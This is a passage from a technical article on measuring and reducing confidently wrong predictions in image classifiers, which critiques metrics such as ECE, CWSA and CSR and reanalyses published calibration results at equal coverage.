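The developer of a classifier rarely knows how serious an error is, and the people who do know may disagree. A hospital pays for the radiologist's time, but the patient bears most of the harm from a missed disease. People who can speak for both should therefore help decide how to weigh confident errors against lost usefulness, before anyone sees which classifier that weighting favours.

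Asking them how many images they would have a radiologist read to catch one wrong label is probably more useful than asking for a cost in money. If the answer is 20, E is 20 times R. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) takes a similar approach for classifiers that can give several labels at once, with two procedures for finding a user's preferred trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

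Few people can defend 20 against 15 or 30, so a report should show a range. For the 10,000-image example, with R = 1:

| Cost of a confident error | Cost per image, before the shift | Cost per image, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 1.62 | 4.85 |

Two break-even points sum up such a table. The system is cheaper than reviewing everything when E / R is below 1 divided by the accepted error rate, which is 29 before the shift and 7.2 after it. It is cheaper than accepting everything when E / R is above (FU + TU) / TU, the number of reviews needed to catch one error, which is 2.4 before the shift and 1.7 after it. An operator who believes the ratio is between 10 and 25 doesn't need a more precise estimate, because throughout that range, with this threshold, the system is worth using on the old images but not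 on the new ones.

The assumption that reviewers are always right needs the same treatment. Asgharnezhad and colleagues cite research in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. Disagreement is not the same as error, since one of two disagreeing readers may be right, but it makes a reviewer error rate of zero hard to believe. If reviewers get a share q of the images wrong, and each of those errors also costs E, a review costs R + qE and the cut-off becomes

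p > 1 − R / E − q

With E = 20 and q = 5%, the cut-off falls from 0.95 to 0.90. After the shift, reviewing everything would cost 2.00 per image and using the classifier would cost 2.50. If q were 10%, reviewing everything would cost 3.00 and using the classifier would cost slightly less, at 2.85, despite its 900 confident errors. This calculation assumes that reviewers do equally well on all images, but they may well do worse on the flagged ones, which are often harder.

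The review cost can change too. In the example, the shift raises the number of reviews from 1,200 to 3,500. A department with enough staff for 1,500 reviews would have to hire people or let patients wait, and either would raise R above its value when the operator chose the threshold.

A single E also gives every error the same weight, although missing a case of COVID-19 may be far worse than a false alarm. If E is 100 for a missed case and 5 for a false alarm, with R still at 1 and reviewers again assumed to be always right, Chow's reasoning gives a cut-off of 0.99 for accepting "normal" and 0.80 for accepting "COVID-19". Calculating the cost per image then requires counting confident errors separately for each predicted label.

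### Confidence-weighted selective accuracy

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, or Don't Predict*, object that the usual measures treat a right label with 91% confidence the same as one with 99.9%. They also object that these measures don't penalise wrong labels for unjustifiably high confidence. Their measure, confidence-weighted selective accuracy (CWSA), gives each accepted prediction a weight that depends on how far its confidence c lies above the threshold:

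φ(c) = (c − τ) / (1 − τ)

Right labels add their weight and wrong labels subtract it:

CWSA = (sum of φ over right accepted labels − sum of φ over wrong accepted labels) / (TC + FC)

With τ = 0.8, a correct label at 0.98 confidence adds 0.9 to the CWSA sum and a wrong one subtracts 0.9. At 0.82 confidence, the amounts are 0.1. A variant, CWSA+, leaves out the subtraction. Errors still lower CWSA+ because they count in the denominator, although Shahnazari and colleagues write that errors have no effect on it.

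CWSA is easy to compute, and its weights can help a tester find the most confident errors. It also detects random guessing. When Shahnazari and colleagues simulated random guesses among three labels, CWSA was negative at all seven thresholds they list.

Their main claim is that CWSA detects overconfidence, but their own simulations undermine this. They compared a "calibrated" classifier, designed to be less confident when wrong, with an "overconfident" one whose confidence was always between 0.9 and 1. The overconfident classifier had the higher CWSA at six of the seven thresholds. The table shows two of those thresholds, with FC% calculated from the reported accuracy and coverage.

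| Threshold | Classifier | Coverage | Accepted error rate | FC% | CWSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | "Calibrated" | 58.4% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | "Overconfident" | 100% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | "Calibrated" | 34.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | "Overconfident" | 100% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 0.49 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier with the better CWSA has about ten times the FC% of the other. With E = 20, its average loss would be 1.14 per image, against 0.76 for the other. The names "overconfident" and "calibrated" are also doubtful. The "overconfident" classifier was right 94.3% of the time with an average confidence of about 95%, so it was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.7 points. The "calibrated" one had an ECE of 13 points. The two differ in whether confidence separates right labels from wrong ones, and it hardly does so in the classifier with the better CWSA.

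The result follows from the formula, in which one confident right label fully offsets one equally confident wrong label. Because most accepted labels are right, a classifier scores better by raising its confidence on everything. The formula also barely penalizes a wrong label just above τ, even though nobody will check it.

CWSA also doesn't measure coverage, because it averages only over accepted labels. A classifier that accepts only one label in a million gets a perfect score of 1 if that label is right and has confidence 1. For the same reason, more confidence in a right label can lower the score. Suppose the acceptance threshold τ is 0.8 and the only accepted label is right with confidence 1, so CWSA is 1. If the confidence of another right label then rises from 0.79 to 0.81, that label is included in the average with a weight of 0.05, and CWSA falls to about 0.53.

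CWSA scores at different thresholds are not comparable because the weights change with the threshold, τ. The "calibrated" classifier's CWSA fell from 0.73 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.03 at 0.99, while its accuracy on accepted labels rose from 93.8% to 100%. Choosing the threshold with the highest CWSA, as Shahnazari and colleagues suggest, would mean accepting all of this classifier's errors.

### Answers with more than one label

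When an image's label is uncertain, some classifiers can give a set of labels, such as "ape or bear". Credal classifiers, for example, work with a range of plausible probabilities and keep every label that those probabilities don't rule out. A set of two labels that includes the right one is less useful than the right label alone, but it is hard to say how much less.

*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) uses a betting game to derive a starting point for scoring classifiers that may return several labels. Their 2012 paper, *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, develops the approach. The house pays 1 for a right label and accepts bets only on single labels, so a classifier that has narrowed the answer to k labels must pick one of them. Picking at random with equal chances wins 1/k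 on average, whichever of the k labels is right, and no other strategy guarantees more. The fair reward, called discounted accuracy, is therefore 1/k if the set contains the right label and 0 if it doesn't.

Zaffalon and colleagues then point out that this reward scores admitting uncertainty no higher than guessing. In their example, two doctors must choose between two diseases. The first always answers "one or the other", and the second picks one at random but presents it as a firm diagnosis. Both have an average discounted accuracy of 0.5, yet most people would prefer the doctor who admits to not knowing. To reflect this preference, utility-discounted accuracy passes the reward through a curve u that lies above the straight line between its fixed ends, u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. This raises the first doctor's score above 0.5 and leaves the second doctor's average at 0.5.

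Studies commonly use two such curves, u65 and u80, which give a right two-label answer 0.65 and 0.80. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) takes these as the ends of the reasonable range. With x as the discounted accuracy, the quadratic versions are

u65(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x²

u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x²

A right answer with three labels earns 0.47 on the first curve and 0.60 on the second.

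The choice of curve can decide which classifier scores higher. Zaffalon and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with a credal one, which can give both labels, on a two-label dataset with training sets of eight sizes. On the cases where the credal classifier gave both labels, the ordinary one was right 59% to 65% of the time across these training sets. The credal classifier therefore matched or beat it when a two-label answer was worth 0.65, but lost its overall advantage at 0.60. Zaffalon and colleagues conclude that testers must establish the user's preferences carefully. The study used simple classifiers on tables of data, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

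With two labels, this measure is equivalent to Chow's rule. The answer "ape or bear" gives the operator no information, so it amounts to a request for review, and the value assigned to it corresponds to the cut-off 1 − R / E. A value of 0.65 implies that a confident error is as bad as about 2.9 reviews, and a value of 0.80 implies 5 reviews. Anyone who considers an error as bad as 20 reviews needs a value of 0.95.

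The difference matters in the 10,000-image example if we treat it as a two-label task and turn every uncertain prediction into a two-label answer. After the shift, the system scores 0.79 per image at the 0.65 setting, above the 0.65 for reviewing everything. At the 0.95 setting, it scores 0.89, below the 0.95 for reviewing everything. Reporting only u65 would therefore favor the system, even though this operator would do better to switch it off and review every image.

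With many labels, the measure suits automatic use of the set better than referral to a person. A classifier that can't rule out any of 1,000 labels scores about 0.002 on either curve, barely more than a wrong answer. But if the image goes to a person who labels it correctly, only one review is needed, however many labels the classifier had left. The measure also gives zero to every answer that lacks the right label, so a wrong single label, which the operator would act on, scores the same as a wrong set that someone might still check.

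The advantage of cautious answers also depends on how many predictions the user adds together. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the day's total. Over many trades, a random guesser's wins and losses average out, and the gap in utility between guessing and admitting ignorance shrinks to zero. Medical use looks more like the patient's case, because a correct diagnosis for one person doesn't make up for a wrong one for another.

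Researchers still use these measures with neural networks. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) applies them to groups of networks and notes that, for a popular family of these measures, finding the best set takes little more computing than sorting the labels by probability. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* lets users set the trade-off between accuracy and precision, and tests the approach on CIFAR images. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) stated that there was no way to assess credal classifiers when some errors are more serious than others. The 2026 paper reports no known extension of the measures to such cases that both behaves sensibly and is quick to compute. For now, an operator who needs a missed disease to count for more than a false alarm is therefore better served by single labels, a review option and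 a table of penalties for each type of error.

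## Comparing classifiers across datasets and thresholds

A comparison between two classifiers can mislead even when its numbers are correct. Many papers rank classifiers by expected calibration error, which doesn't count confident errors. Other papers compare FC% at one shared threshold, which tends to favour the classifier that accepts fewer images.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, a tester sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, often 15 groups of equal width, and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, giving larger groups more weight:

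ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − average confidence(B)|

Here |B| is the number of predictions in group B and N is the total.

Suppose a tester divides confidences into ten equal groups, and all 1,000 test images fall in the top one, from 0.9 to 1. The classifier gives 500 images a confidence of 0.91 and labels all of them correctly. It gives the other 500 a confidence of 0.99 and labels 450 correctly. The group's accuracy is 95% and its average confidence is 0.95, so ECE is zero. But an operator who accepts confidences above 0.95 would act on the second 500 labels, and a tenth of those are wrong, although their confidence implies one in a hundred. These 50 errors are 5% of the test images, so FC% is 5%.

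Narrower groups would expose this problem, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes confident errors. Its expected FC% depends only on the confidence cᵢ of each accepted label:

FC% = (1 / N) × Σ (1 − cᵢ), summed over the accepted labels

ECE also gives a 5-point gap the same weight at every confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, this gap means that 50% of the labels are wrong instead of the expected 45%, or 1.1 times as many. At 0.95, it means that 10% are wrong instead of 5%, or twice as many. The gap at 0.95 matters far more to an operator who accepts only confident labels.

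Lowering ECE can make errors harder to catch. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested popular calibration methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110, a network from 2015. Many of the methods made confidence worse at separating right labels from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the methods often reducing overconfidence by lowering average confidence to match accuracy, which doesn't require lowering confidence more for wrong labels than for right ones.

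### The Calibrated Size Ratio

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose a measure that gives errors more weight the more confident they are. A wrong label with confidence c counts as 1 / (1 − c), so an error at 0.9 counts as 10, one at 0.99 as 100 and one at 0.999 as 1,000. The Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) adds these up and divides by the number of predictions:

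CSR = (1 / N) × Σ 1 / (1 − cᵢ), summed over the wrong labels

A calibrated classifier has a CSR of about 1. Among n labels with confidence c, it gets about n(1 − c) wrong, and each error counts as 1 / (1 − c), so the errors add up to about n. In the example with an ECE of zero, the 50 errors at 0.99 confidence give a CSR of 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5. A calibrated classifier would need about 5,000 images, five times as many, to reach the same total.

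The CSR of a calibrated classifier still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly

σ = (1 / N) × √(Σ cᵢ / (1 − cᵢ)), summed over all labels

In the same example, σ is 0.23, so a CSR of 5 is about 17 standard deviations above 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use the normal distribution to convert this distance into a "risk probability". This value is one minus a p-value, although they describe it as the probability that the classifier's confidence is risky. A value of 90% means that a calibrated classifier would produce a lower CSR nine times out of ten, not that the classifier being tested has a 90% chance of being overconfident.

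They also prove that ECE can be almost zero while CSR is arbitrarily large. They take a set of predictions with zero ECE and add one wrong label with confidence 1 − δ. This raises ECE by less than 1 / N but adds 1 / (Nδ) to CSR, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. With N = 10,000 images and δ at one in a million, ECE stays below 0.01 percentage points and CSR is at least 100.

The same construction shows how much a single label can affect CSR, because the classifier in the proof may have made only one confident error in 10,000 predictions. But a small test can miss the rare, very confident errors that affect CSR most. When Martin-Maroto and colleagues simulated a calibrated classifier with most of its confidences very close to 1, its CSR averaged only 0.48 in tests of 100 predictions because these errors usually didn't occur.

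The tests on real data used 15 datasets and XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on 2 of the datasets without calibration, on 10 after isotonic calibration, and on none after Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to the scores. On census data, isotonic calibration lowered ECE from 3.0 to 1.2 points but raised CSR from 0.95 to about 33,000.

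The size of these values is partly arbitrary. Isotonic calibration can give a label a confidence of exactly 1, and one wrong label there would make CSR infinite. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore cap confidence just below 1, so that an error at the cap counts as 100 million. Three errors at the cap among 114 cases would produce the study's largest CSR, 2.6 million on a breast cancer dataset, and would also fit the reported accuracy of 97.4%. This CSR correctly shows that the classifier was certain and wrong, but its size mostly reflects the cap.

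The evidence on images is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, isotonic calibration lowered ECE from 3.9 to 1.4 points and CSR from 1.19 to 1.08. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CSR after isotonic calibration was 1.02. XGBoost is also a poor stand-in for an image network, since it labelled only 59% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

CSR is therefore a useful check for errors with implausibly high confidence, but it can't replace FC%. If the 500 labels at 0.99 confidence in the earlier example were at 0.96 instead, CSR would fall from 5 to 1.25, but an operator with a threshold of 0.95 would still act on the same 50 wrong labels.

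### A method that worsens calibration on purpose

Gharoun and colleagues also object to using ECE to guide decisions. In their 2025 calibration study, cited in earlier sections, they propose "dual calibration", which produces fewer confident errors but a higher ECE.

Their method builds on isotonic regression. For each label, ordinary isotonic regression sorts held-out predictions by the probability the network gave that label. It then fits the outcomes with a step function that never decreases as the probability rises. Where a higher probability comes with a lower success rate, it merges the neighbouring predictions and gives them all their average success rate. After doing this for every label, it rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1.

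Dual calibration first tries to guess which predictions are wrong, then treats the two groups differently. For each new image, it takes these steps:

1. It runs the network repeatedly with dropout and averages the probabilities.
2. It finds the 20 images with the most similar features in a separate labelled set.
3. For each of these neighbours, it computes 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the neighbour's correct label. It then takes a high quantile q of the 20 results.
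4. It forms a conformal set, a set of plausible labels for the new image, by keeping every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If the set contains only the network's chosen label, it marks the prediction as "putatively correct". Otherwise, it marks it as "putatively incorrect".
6. It applies ordinary isotonic calibration to the first group and a second calibrator, which lowers confidence, to the other.

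Suppose the neighbours are easy images and q is 0.2, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.8 to enter the set. A new image with 0.95 for "dog" goes into the first group, while one with 0.7 for "dog" has an empty set and goes into the second. If the neighbours are hard and q is 0.8, the cut-off falls to 0.2. An image with 0.7 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" then has two labels in its set, so it also goes into the second group. The neighbours change only the cut-off and can't replace the most probable label with another, because any set with a single label contains the most probable one.

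The second calibrator mixes the network's probabilities with an even split over all C labels:

new probability = β × old probability + (1 − β) / C

Gharoun and colleagues fit this with isotonic regression, but the targets are the formula's output, which already rises with the original probability. The regression therefore returns the formula unchanged and learns nothing from the correct labels. With β at 0.9 and 20 labels, a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.86. If the remaining 0.05 was all on one other label, entropy rises from 0.07 to 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale.

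### The reported result

Gharoun and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and two versions of CIFAR-100, one with its 100 fine classes and one with its 20 broad classes. They extracted features with two pretrained networks, BiT and CoAtNet, and trained new final layers on those features. They merged each dataset's training and test images into one pool of 60,000 and split it at random 30 times, using 55% for training and 15% each for the neighbour search, calibration and testing. They then applied five entropy thresholds, from 0.2 to 0.6.

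The most striking result comes from the 20 broad classes with BiT. Coverage is the sum of the reported TC and FC percentages.

| Method | ECE | FC% at τ = 0.2 | Coverage at τ = 0.2 | FC% at τ = 0.5 | Coverage at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 9.72 points | 0.41% | 28.7% | 7.68% | 71.5% |
| Focal loss | 3.57 points | 0.87% | 36.7% | 8.76% | 74.1% |
| Isotonic | 1.96 points | 0.91% | 39.1% | 10.88% | 81.4% |
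| Dual calibration | 6.46 points | 0.85% | 39.8% | 4.80% | 63.6% |

At a threshold of 0.5, isotonic calibration had the lowest ECE but also the highest FC%. Dual calibration cut FC% by 56% relative to isotonic calibration, although its ECE was more than three times as high. Gharoun and colleagues conclude that deliberately giving up some calibration can make a classifier safer.

The ranking is different at a threshold of 0.2, where the uncalibrated network has the lowest FC% and the other three are nearly equal. Dual calibration has a lower FC% than isotonic calibration in three of the six combinations of task and network at 0.2, and in all six at 0.5. Gharoun and colleagues use these same test results to recommend 0.5 as the best trade-off, and they note that their method has its largest advantage at that threshold.

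Differences in coverage may explain the result at 0.5 more simply. The four methods have the same order by FC% as by coverage, so the method that accepts the fewest images also makes the fewest confident errors. Isotonic calibration improved ECE here by making an underconfident network more confident, which moved many images below the entropy threshold. Dual calibration lowers confidence in the predictions it treats as unreliable instead of raising it.

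It flags many correct predictions as likely errors. In this test, it put 47% of the images in the "putatively incorrect" group, and 62% of those were classified correctly. The group contained about 85% of all the errors. But if an operator accepted only the "putatively correct" group, coverage would be 52.9% and FC% would be 3.3%, compared with about 2.9% for isotonic calibration at the same coverage.

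### Comparing at equal coverage

An entropy threshold of 0.5 selects a different share of images after two different calibrations, because calibration changes the entropy of the predictions. With two labels, mixing every prediction with a 50/50 split would lower coverage at any fixed threshold, and would usually lower FC% too. The images would stay in the same order by entropy, so an operator could get exactly the same result by tightening the threshold instead.

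A fairer question is how many confident errors each method makes when both accept the same share of images. At τ = 0.5, dual calibration accepts 63.6%. Isotonic calibration accepts 55.5% at τ = 0.3, with an FC% of 3.23, and 69.7% at τ = 0.4, with an FC% of 6.72. A straight line between those two points gives an FC% of 5.23 at 63.6% coverage:

3.23 + (63.6 − 55.5) / (69.7 − 55.5) × (6.72 − 3.23) ≈ 5.23

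Dual calibration's FC% of 4.80 is about 8% lower than isotonic calibration's, not 56% lower. Even 8% is probably an overestimate, because FC% rises faster as coverage grows, so a straight line between two points lies above the true curve. Fitting a curve through the neighbouring points gives isotonic calibration an FC% of about 5.0, which reduces the improvement to around 5%.

The next table repeats the straight-line calculation for every task and network, using the reported counts.

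| Task and network | Coverage of dual calibration at τ = 0.5 | FC%, dual calibration | FC%, isotonic at τ = 0.5 | FC%, isotonic at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, BiT | 81.5% | 2.36% | 4.25% | 2.38% |
| 10 classes, CoAtNet | 92.6% | 3.59% | 3.94% | 3.62% |
| 20 classes, BiT | 63.6% | 4.80% | 10.88% | 5.23% |
| 20 classes, CoAtNet | 66.2% | 5.20% | 9.16% | 4.77% |
| 100 classes, BiT | 64.3% | 11.11% | 16.16% | 10.32% |
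| 100 classes, CoAtNet | 68.5% | 10.41% | 15.87% | 9.89% |

At the shared threshold, dual calibration does better than isotonic calibration in all six comparisons. At equal coverage, it is clearly better only for the 20 classes with BiT. The two methods perform equally well on CIFAR-10, and dual calibration does 5% to 9% worse in the other three rows. In those three rows, an operator could have made fewer confident errors, without reviewing more images, by using isotonic calibration with a stricter threshold.

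The gain with BiT on 20 classes does seem real, and it is larger at lower coverage. At τ = 0.4, dual calibration accepts 52.9% of images, and the same calculation gives it an FC% about 17% lower than isotonic calibration's. The reported reduction at that threshold was 65%.

UG-Mean, which combines the rates for right and wrong labels, doesn't prevent this problem, although Gharoun and colleagues use it for that purpose. On the 20 classes with BiT, dual calibration scores 0.76 and isotonic calibration scores 0.66 at τ = 0.5. But isotonic calibration scores 0.75 at τ = 0.3, its best threshold in the study, so the gap nearly disappears when each method uses a threshold that suits it.

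### What thirty random splits can establish

Gharoun and colleagues support their comparisons with significance tests over the 30 splits. At τ = 0.5, dual calibration had a lower FC% than isotonic calibration in all six cases, each with a p-value that rounds to zero. The tests treat the splits as independent, but all 30 reuse the same 60,000 images. Any two test sets of 9,000 images share about 1,350, and any two training sets of 33,000 share about 18,000.

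More splits of the same pool would lower the p-values without adding any photographs. With 30 runs, their one-sided test can give a p-value no lower than 1 / 2³⁰, or about 0.0000000009, which they report for several of the ECE comparisons. A p-value this low means that one method did better in every split. That is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split, but weak evidence about a new collection of images. Repeating the splits also can't correct for the difference in coverage, which is just as consistent from split to split.

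The study tested no shifted images, so we can't tell from its results whether dual calibration would help with a new camera or new subtypes. Step 2 would still find 20 neighbours for such an image, but they would all be images of the old kind, even if none of them closely resembled it.

The study's ECE and FC% figures may also come from different runs. For dual calibration, Gharoun and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.6% alongside the ECE of 6.46, but the accuracy calculated from the counts at τ = 0.5 is 78.8%. For focal loss with BiT on 100 classes, the reported accuracy is 53.4% and the calculated accuracy is 58.1%. These differences don't affect the comparison at equal coverage, which uses only the counts.

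### Comparing across datasets

FC% differs between datasets even when the uncertainty score works equally well on all of them. With BiT, isotonic calibration and τ = 0.5, the study gives these results:

| Number of classes | Error rate | UFPR | FC% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7% | 49.0% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 21.0% | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 31.3% | 51.5% | 16.2% |

FC% almost quadruples from the top of the table to the bottom, nearly all of it because the network makes more errors. The uncertainty score misses about half of the errors on every task, so the rise in FC% alone doesn't show that the score fails when there are many classes. Even the full table isn't a proper test of that, because the same entropy threshold is looser with more labels.

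### Curves and the areas under them

A comparison at one coverage can still depend on which coverage the tester picks. A risk–coverage curve shows an error rate at every coverage. To draw it, the tester sorts the images by the classifier's confidence, highest first, then accepts the first image, the first two, and so on until all are accepted, plotting the error rate at each step.

The area under this curve summarises it in one number, which depends on the error rate used. The older measure, AURC, which FD-Shifts used, averages the accepted error rate over all coverages. Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, which uses FC% instead.

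An example with ten images and two errors per classifier shows the difference. Classifier A makes its errors on its most confident and least confident predictions, while classifier B makes them on its fifth and sixth most confident. When each accepts only its most confident prediction, the accepted error rate is 100% for A and zero for B. A's rate then falls to 50%, 33%, 25% and so on as it accepts more correct predictions. Averaged over the ten steps, the accepted error rate is 30% for A and 15% for B, so B looks twice as good by AURC.

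The area under the FC% curve is 0.10 for both. A's first error adds the same one image in ten to FC% at every step. Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives such an early error too much weight, because the accepted error rate divides it by the small number of labels accepted so far.

AUGRC follows directly from accuracy and error ranking, the chance that a right label outranks a wrong one:

AUGRC = (1 − error ranking) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

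AUGRC equals half the chance that the more confident of two randomly chosen predictions is wrong. A and B each have an accuracy of 0.8 and an error-ranking score of 0.5, so their AUGRC is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.10. AUGRC can't exceed 0.5, and lower is better.

The second term remains even if the confidence score ranks every right label above every wrong one, because the curve runs to full coverage, where the operator accepts all the errors. This makes the formula useful for comparing datasets. For the convolutional network in FD-Shifts, it gives an AUGRC of 0.007 on ordinary BREEDS images and 0.117 on unseen subtypes. With perfect ranking, the AUGRC on unseen subtypes would still be 0.066, so a better confidence score could remove less than half of it.

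Neither area is enough to choose a classifier. In the example, A and B have the same AUGRC, but an operator who accepts the four most confident labels gets one error from A and none from B. An operator who accepts the top eight gets one error from A and two from B. AUGRC gives equal weight to every coverage, including ones that no operator would choose. A hospital that can review 20% to 30% of its images should therefore look at the curve between 70% and 80% coverage before the area.

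### What a fair comparison table contains

For ordinary images, a fair table lists each classifier's error rate and its FC% at several coverages chosen in advance. The table can also include ECE, but ECE shouldn't determine the ranking. The table below uses this format for the 20 classes with BiT, interpolating linearly between the thresholds that Gharoun and colleagues report.

| Method | Error rate | ECE | FC% at 40% coverage | FC% at 60% coverage | FC% at 75% coverage |
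|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 21.2% | 9.7 points | 1.4% | 4.6% | 8.9% |
| Focal loss | 22.8% | 3.6 points | 1.3% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Isotonic | 21.0% | 2.0 points | 1.0% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Dual calibration | 21.2% | 6.5 points | 0.9% | 4.0% | 8.4% |

Isotonic calibration had the worst FC% at τ = 0.5, but here it comes second at every coverage. Dual calibration is still first, but its lead shrinks to 0.2 points at 75% coverage, and linear interpolation could be off by about that much. With the original predictions, the tester could compute the exact FC% at each coverage instead of interpolating.

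The table should also have separate rows for each dataset and include the number of test images, the four counts behind each percentage, and paired intervals for the differences between classifiers. The tester should say whether repeated runs used new images, newly trained networks or only new splits, because each measures a different source of random variation.

A different rule applies to shifted images, because the operator can't adjust the threshold to restore the old coverage. The tester should match the classifiers' coverage on ordinary validation images, keep both thresholds fixed, and report coverage, FC% and the accepted error rate on each shifted set. Suppose two classifiers each accept 80% of ordinary scans, and on scans from a new camera one accepts 60% and the other 78%. The first classifier's lower coverage is part of the result, because its score responded to the change. The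 risk–coverage curves on the new scans can show whether its score also separates errors from correct answers better, or whether it only rejects more scans.

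## Reducing confident errors and checking for them in use

If a method only makes a classifier less confident, an operator could get the same benefit from a stricter threshold. A method is worth using only if it corrects wrong labels or lowers their confidence relative to correct ones, and still does so when the images change.

### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Temperature scaling, the simplest recalibration, divides every logit by one constant T before softmax:

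p = softmax(z / T)

The tester picks the temperature T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on labelled validation images. For the cat photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1, a T of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.844 to 0.629. The label is still "cat", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest.

Temperature scaling hardly changes how images rank by confidence. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured error ranking in 48 runs of convolutional networks and got an average of 87.6% both with and without temperature scaling. The method therefore helps an operator who reads confidence as a probability, as Chow's rule requires, but offers almost nothing to one who sets the threshold by coverage.

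An ensemble averages the probabilities of separately trained networks. As with dropout runs, disagreement between the networks lowers the confidence of a prediction and can rank it below predictions for other images. Ensembles performed best on corrupted photographs in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, but each extra network requires more computation.

### Calibration under real shifts

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on changes that happen in practice. These included new subtypes, new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places.

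For a single network, the most effective step was adding photographs of surface textures to the calibration images, even though the textures have nothing to do with any of the tasks. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. On shifted images, temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifts. Once every calibrator had the textures, the differences between calibrators were not significant. The textures helped even with medical scans, which look nothing like them.

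The textures may help because they push the fit towards lower confidence on all images, which suits a network that is overconfident on shifted ones. That would also explain why, on five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration on shifted images came with worse calibration on familiar ones.

Changing the training can have a similar effect. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a wider gap between the logits, but label smoothing trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1. With two labels and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the target for the right label is 0.975. The loss is then lowest at a gap of

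ln(0.975 / 0.025) ≈ 3.7

and any wider gap raises it. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a bonus for high entropy. Among networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated, this combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, though, no training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

Pretraining made a larger difference. Networks that started from large pretrained models, such as DINOv2 and CLIP, were better calibrated on shifted images than networks trained from scratch, with every calibrator tested. A separate test indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than model size. Ensembles of three networks improved calibration further, and ensembles of pretrained networks gave the best results overall.

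In an ensemble, calibrating each network before averaging worked better on shifted images, while calibrating the average often worked better on familiar ones. Although the textures helped single networks a lot, they often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidence enough.

All these results are for ECE and the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities), not for FC%. Recalibrating with one temperature barely changes the order of the images, so the gains probably make a fixed threshold safer without helping to catch more errors at the same coverage. The case for pretraining and ensembles is stronger because both also improved the predictions, and FC% can't exceed the error rate. The pretraining results on the two tasks built from BREEDS need some caution because the pretraining data may have included the "unseen" subtypes.

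### Checking a label against similar images

Another approach is to look at how the network behaves on similar images. In their evidence-retrieval study, Gharoun and colleagues replaced the single entropy threshold with a comparison against three neighbours:

1. Run the network many times with dropout. For each label, take the probability that 90% of the runs exceed and call it the belief in that label. Whatever the beliefs leave over counts as "don't know".
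2. Find the three images with the most similar features in a separate evidence set, and compute their beliefs in the same way.
3. Combine the neighbours' beliefs by Dempster's rule, which strengthens a label when several sources support it and discounts it when they conflict.
4. Accept the new label only if the neighbours favour the same one, and both the network's own belief and the combined belief reach a threshold.

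Suppose three neighbours each have a belief of 0.6 in "dog" and 0.4 in "don't know". The combined belief in "dog" is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. If the third neighbour supports "cat" instead, it falls to 0.68.

Gharoun and colleagues report that, at their chosen settings, their method made 182 confident errors on 9,000 CIFAR-100 test images with the BiT network, compared with 599 for the best entropy threshold. But the entropy threshold accepted 35% more images, so the next table uses the study's counts to compare the two at equal coverage. In the last column, the lower figure is a linear extrapolation from the two nearest stricter thresholds, and the higher figure is a linear interpolation between the thresholds on either side.

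| Task and network | Images accepted | Confident errors, evidence retrieval | Confident errors, entropy at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, BiT | 6,710 | 104 | 124 to 127 |
| 10 classes, ViT | 7,747 | 38 | 46 to 50 |
| 20 classes, BiT | 5,652 | 383 | 432 to 447 |
| 20 classes, ViT | 5,683 | 162 | 209 to 236 |
| 100 classes, BiT | 3,533 | 182 | 272 to 283 |
| 100 classes, ViT | 4,695 | 122 | 189 to 257 |

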